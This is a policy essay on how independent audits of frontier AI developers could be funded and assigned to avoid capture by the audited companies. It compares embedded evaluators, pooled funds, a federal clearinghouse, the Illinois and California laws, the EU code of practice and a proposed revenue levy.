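Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners in its offices to notice dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic.

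Bank examiners differ from METR mainly in that they have legal powers. In the United States they can demand a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them can be a crime. Their agencies can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR has no such powers, and Anthropic can ask it to leave.

Bank examiners also work in larger teams. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Krell thinks this kind of comparison counts against Anthropic and would like the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable. But JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees and Anthropic has far fewer, so the difference is smaller relative to company size. The examiners also failed to prevent traders in London from losing the bank more than $6 billion that year.

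METR can publish findings about individual companies, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally secret. Examiners don't need publicity because the regulator can act on their reports. METR has no regulator behind it, and publication is its main way to pressure a company. Limits on what METR can publish therefore matter more than similar limits on an examiner would.

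Examiners who spend years inside a bank can also become too sympathetic to it. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw, even though the supervisors had legal powers and did not need the banks' permission to be there. METR's staff have neither protection, and Anthropic encourages the employees they work alongside to treat them as colleagues. Rotating the team would reduce this risk, but new members would need time to learn how the company works.

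Government investigators could obtain some information that evaluators cannot. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. The commission can demand documents and sworn testimony. A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse anyone from such a demand, so the commission could probably question evaluators about what they saw inside a company. This would make evaluators' knowledge more useful to the government but could make companies more reluctant to give them access.

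## Arrangements that separate the auditor from the company's money

An AI company can influence its auditor even when somebody else pays. It may still choose the auditor, decide what the auditor examines, avoid a second check of the findings, and end the relationship if it dislikes what the auditor finds. Donors pay for METR's work at Anthropic, for example, but Anthropic chose to give METR access and can withdraw it.

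### Changing the payer alone

The hypothetical auditor that earns $200,000 a year from a client would lose about $559,000 in expected future income by giving an honest but unfavorable report. If an independent fund paid the same fee but the company still picked the auditor, the auditor would lose just as much, because it would lose the same work.

Random assignment removes the auditor's expected loss from an unfavorable report, but some of that loss returns if the company can reject the fund's choice of auditor. If an unfavorable report lowers the auditor's chance of returning by only ten percentage points, instead of the 45 in the original example, the expected loss is about $124,000, more than a fifth of the original amount.

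The scope of an audit is a separate problem. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, does its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, so central payment and random assignment would not help if the company still wrote the scope. Back-checks would not help much either, since a second team repeating the same narrow tests would get the same answer.

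The public needs someone who can remove careless auditors, and a licensing system provides this. It does not provide the protection auditors need from clients that want to replace them for being strict.

In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute selected Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI and the institute would develop the criteria together, but developers could still choose whether to take part and whether to share their results with the institute. Government selection also did not prevent conflicts of interest. Scale AI mainly sold training data for AI, so it had an interest in good relations with developers, and four months after its selection Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of it.

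### A pooled fund

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled fund for AI audits. Several payers would contribute, and the fund, rather than the company being audited, would choose and pay the auditors. An independent non-profit would run it, partly because competitors that pool their money can raise antitrust concerns. As a precedent, they cite the AI Safety Fund, an industry-backed research fund that the non-profit Meridian Institute initially managed.

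The fund would define who counts as an independent assessor. Candidates would need a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security. The fund would also approve a set of evaluation methods and update them as the technology changed.

Koivula and Tlaie want industry, academics and non-profits to help write these requirements. Including industry is sensible because the companies know their own systems best, but a company that cannot choose its assessor could still influence the audit by arguing for a list of approved methods that its models handle well. Koivula and Tlaie accept that "funding alone is not enough" and also call for professional rules and the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person must check important work.

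### The proposed clearinghouse

A more ambitious plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), came out on 28 September, the day before the White House accord. Its authors, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, propose a federal clearinghouse that would stand between AI developers and private auditors. It would work in roughly four steps:

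1. Congress creates the clearinghouse and gives the government direct oversight of AI audit firms.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors that meet minimum benchmarks and standards.
3. Developers that opt in pay a fee, which finances the accredited auditors and helps new ones enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse acts as a neutral intermediary and assigns an auditor to each audit.

The last step, taking the choice of auditor away from the company, is the most valuable because it removes the auditor's reason to please a particular client. Most other proposals would leave that choice with the company. The Federation of American Scientists compares AI with crash tests, aircraft certification, drug approval and financial audits, but the financial comparison does not support this part of the plan. Listed companies have accredited auditors overseen by a public regulator, but they still choose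 those auditors themselves.

The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the clearinghouse scheme. A developer that disliked a report could leave, which would take its money away from every auditor in the scheme. Each auditor would have less reason to be lenient than if its client paid it directly, but auditors as a group would still want to keep the largest developers happy. Developers would also need a reason to join. Credibility might be enough for some, but companies with problems to hide would have the least reason to volunteer.

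Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing partly because they think federal agencies are losing their independence. They cite two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' habit of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss agency heads. But the clearinghouse would face the same political pressure, since an administration that can tell the US testing centre to stop publishing could also press a clearinghouse to accredit friendly auditors. Choosing each auditor at random from the accredited firms would at least limit how much such pressure could affect any one audit.

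### Oversight of the auditors

Brundage and colleagues focus on how auditors should behave and who should oversee them. They recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, which would reveal shareholdings, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit roles. The cooling-off periods would prevent an engineer from leaving a developer and immediately auditing it, or an auditor from taking a job at a company right after giving it a lenient report.

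They also recommend standard terms of engagement, to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. If every auditor insists on the same access and the same right to publish, a developer cannot get easier terms on either by going elsewhere, though it could still pick the auditor with the most lenient reputation. Auditors should be able to set their own criteria and change the scope when they find something unexpected. The company would get a chance to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions.

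Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Their other safeguards would be useful whoever pays, but disclosure and cooling-off periods do little to reduce an auditor's fear of losing a client. Payment is therefore more important than its brief treatment among their main recommendations might suggest.

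To supervise the auditors, they propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American regulator of accounting firms. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and specialist endorsements. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. These assessments would provide some check on the auditors, although AI companies would pay for part of them.

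Two of their other ideas could give developers a reason to join a scheme like the clearinghouse. Governments could require companies that want to sell them AI to be audited and to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers, like the association that insured German boilers, would probably prefer a strict auditor to a lenient one.

The paper's many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be subject to its proposed rules. Not every author endorses every claim. These evaluators could gain business if audits became normal, but cooling-off periods and mandatory disclosure would make their own work harder, so the proposals don't simply serve their commercial interests.

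### Illinois

Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of frontier developers. Neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. It applies to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500m. They will need an audit every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

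In Illinois, the developer chooses its own auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must "retain" an independent third party to check its compliance and internal controls. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final vote, also lets the developer pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. It bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other.

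This ban would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire. It might not stop Accenture, because the text does not define "financial interest" and a joint business group is not a shareholding. A fee clearly does not count as a financial interest, however much the auditor depends on it.

In several respects, Illinois has adopted the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Unlike Gujarat's rules, the Illinois audit provisions do not limit an auditor's tenure or require official certification. They include no back-checks, but they do require the auditor to have experience with experts in frontier AI safety, explain its methods and list its staff's conflicts of interest.

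The developer also determines most of the audit's scope, because the law requires each developer to write a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks whether it did. A developer that made vague promises would therefore get a favourable audit more easily than one that made strict ones. The auditor has a right to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, which is better access than most AI evaluators get today. However, the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

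Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets or security, for example, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so the officials who enforce the law may not see everything the auditor wrote.

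The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A six-person team would cost $2.1m a year even at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per person. A developer could therefore save money by skipping a thorough audit and paying the first fine, though the publicity would probably deter it. A simple compliance audit may cost much less than $2.1m.

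### California

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public registry. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer audits of the controls companies need to comply with state law, and clients can choose any auditor on the registry.

The law forbids an audit if the auditor has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, but "reasonable compensation" from the client does not by itself count as one. Auditors may not review systems they helped to design, and an individual may not audit work they were responsible for at the client during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law only bans them from seeking or accepting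 a job with the client during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

Licensed accountants can satisfy these independence rules by following their own profession's rules instead. This avoids duplication, and large accounting firms will probably use this option. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. But CalMatters' text of the law requires auditors to give their reports only to the client, so outsiders may have little evidence for a complaint.

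SB 813 adds a more select group, "independent verification organizations". By January 2028, a state agency must set the criteria for designating them and the procedure for suspending them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organizations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but may not accept payment that depends on the results. They must also be independent of the company in their operations and management, and reach their conclusions free of its control.

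An earlier version of the law, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have given the work to a new state commission. The final law gives it to the existing Government Operations Agency, which costs less, but the agency answers to the governor. The agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have a say in the standards.

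Developers do not have to use a designated organisation. They might still want to, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from their AI could consider an audit done to an approved standard, though the audit would not settle the case.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires third-party audits only for some "high-risk" systems, as *LawAI Research Notes II* points out. For the most capable general-purpose models, the provisions on outside evaluation are in the code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed it by September 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these provisions.

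A company that signs the code agrees to have independent external evaluators test its models, and it chooses the evaluators itself. It can skip this testing if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Under the code, evaluators are independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and the company does not control their conclusions. As written, this definition is stricter than either state's rule, but an evaluator with four clients could depend on each of them without any one contract looking unusual.

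| Rule | Outside assessment compulsory? | Who selects | Who pays | Main test of independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | Developer may pay, but not by result | No financial interest in each other |
| California AB 1405 | No | Client, from a registry | Client may pay reasonable compensation | No interest likely to impair independence |
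| California SB 813 | No | Client, if it wants an approved organisation | Client may pay market rates, but not by result | No operational or management dependence, no control over conclusions |
| EU code of practice | For companies that sign, with exceptions | Developer | Normally the developer | No financial, operational or management dependence |

All four leave the choice of auditor to the company. The American rules address payments that depend on the audit's result, but not the chance that a strict auditor will lose next year's contract. By March 2024, commenters had raised this concern with NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the agency reported their worry that companies could capture the auditors they hire, and it favoured more federal support for independent auditing.

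### What a levy could raise

A compulsory levy on developers could pay for auditors assigned by someone other than the developers. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70bn, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65bn by the end of July. A levy of 0.1% on the combined $135bn would raise about $135m a year.

These revenue figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They are also annualised from a short recent period, so a levy on the previous year's actual revenue would raise much less while the companies are growing this quickly. But even if the true total were a quarter lower, the levy would raise about $101m.

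| Source of money | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| Levy of 0.1% on OpenAI and Anthropic | $135m |
| Proposed for the US testing centre in the draft Great American AI Act | $100m |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026/27 plan | $81m |
| US testing centre's appropriation | $10m |

The draft act's figure comes from Transformer and is only the amount the bill would authorise. A 0.1% levy would raise more than the current British plan and the American appropriation combined. At $350,000 to $1m per person, it could pay for 22 to 64 full-time teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic. There are probably too few qualified people for that many teams, so a new fund might do better to start small and spend part of its money on training.

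The companies could afford this levy. Anthropic plans to invest an average of $200m a year in embedded evaluation, more than the levy would take from both companies together. However, Anthropic would not control how the levy is spent, whereas it decides how to spend the $200m.

A levy on revenue would be harder to apply to Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. Taxing all their revenue would fund AI audits largely from advertising, while taxing only AI revenue would encourage companies to report it as other revenue. A legislature could avoid both problems by setting a total budget and dividing the cost among companies by another measure, such as the computing power each uses for training.

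### Objections and replies

One objection is that the largest payers could capture the fund. In the example, OpenAI would supply about 52% of the money and Anthropic the rest. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. It would test models that they volunteer up to 30 days before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* objects that his proposal "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured".

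The fund's independence depends on whether the companies paying into it can leave and whether they run it. OpenAI could halve the income of a voluntary fund of this size by withdrawing. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but the companies could still lobby. The fund could limit their influence by keeping them off its board and fixing its budget for several years. American stockbrokers cannot simply leave FINRA and stay in business, and a government agency supervises it, so a purely voluntary AI version would lack two of its main protections.

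A second worry is that random selection might assign an unqualified auditor. Critics have cited a shortage of competent auditors even where companies choose their own. During debate on Illinois's law, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added rules on who could do the work. The industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". In California, business groups argued that AB 1405 was premature because there were too few standards and qualified auditors, according to a legislative analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

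These are good reasons to limit the draw to qualified teams. Suppose the fund has eight accredited teams, three of them qualified in biology, and one of those has a conflict of interest. The fund can still draw between the remaining two, and neither can improve its chances by being lenient. If only one team is suitable, the assignment is not random, but the company still does not make it. Assignments could also last two or three years, because a team that changes companies every year would spend much of its time learning how each one works.

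TechNet's point about subjective judgment is harder to answer, because where standards are vague, two competent teams could reach different conclusions, and a company might reasonably feel that its result depended on luck. A right to correct factual errors would help, as would having a second team review the most serious findings. If the company chose its own auditor, the judgments would be just as subjective, and the company could pick whose judgment to accept.

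A captured clearinghouse could also weaken every audit in the country, whereas if one company picks a bad auditor, other companies may still have good ones. Several evaluators that share one donor face a similar risk. This risk is a strong argument against letting one organisation accredit, assign, pay and re-check the auditors.

The fund could publish its rules and its list of eligible teams before each draw, so that outsiders could look for favouritism. With four eligible teams, a fair draw would have a one in 64 chance of giving a company the same team, named in advance, three times in a row. A separate body could do the back-checks, and public institutes and donor-funded evaluators could continue their own tests. Even if those tests covered much less, they would make it harder for a captured clearinghouse to explain why its auditors kept missing problems that others found.

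A compulsory levy requires legislation, and Congress has not yet passed even the modest bill to make the US testing centre permanent. Developers could set up a voluntary pool sooner. Anthropic, which already favours pooled or government funding, could start by letting someone else control part of its planned spending.

Illinois has already taken a step towards a levy. The disclosure section of the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text requires large frontier developers to pay a proportional share of the state's costs of administering the law. The money does not pay for the audits, but a legislature that can charge developers for the regulator's staff could also charge them for auditors and let the regulator assign those auditors. Illinois has until the first audits fall due in January 2028 to make that change, unless Congress overrides the state's law first.
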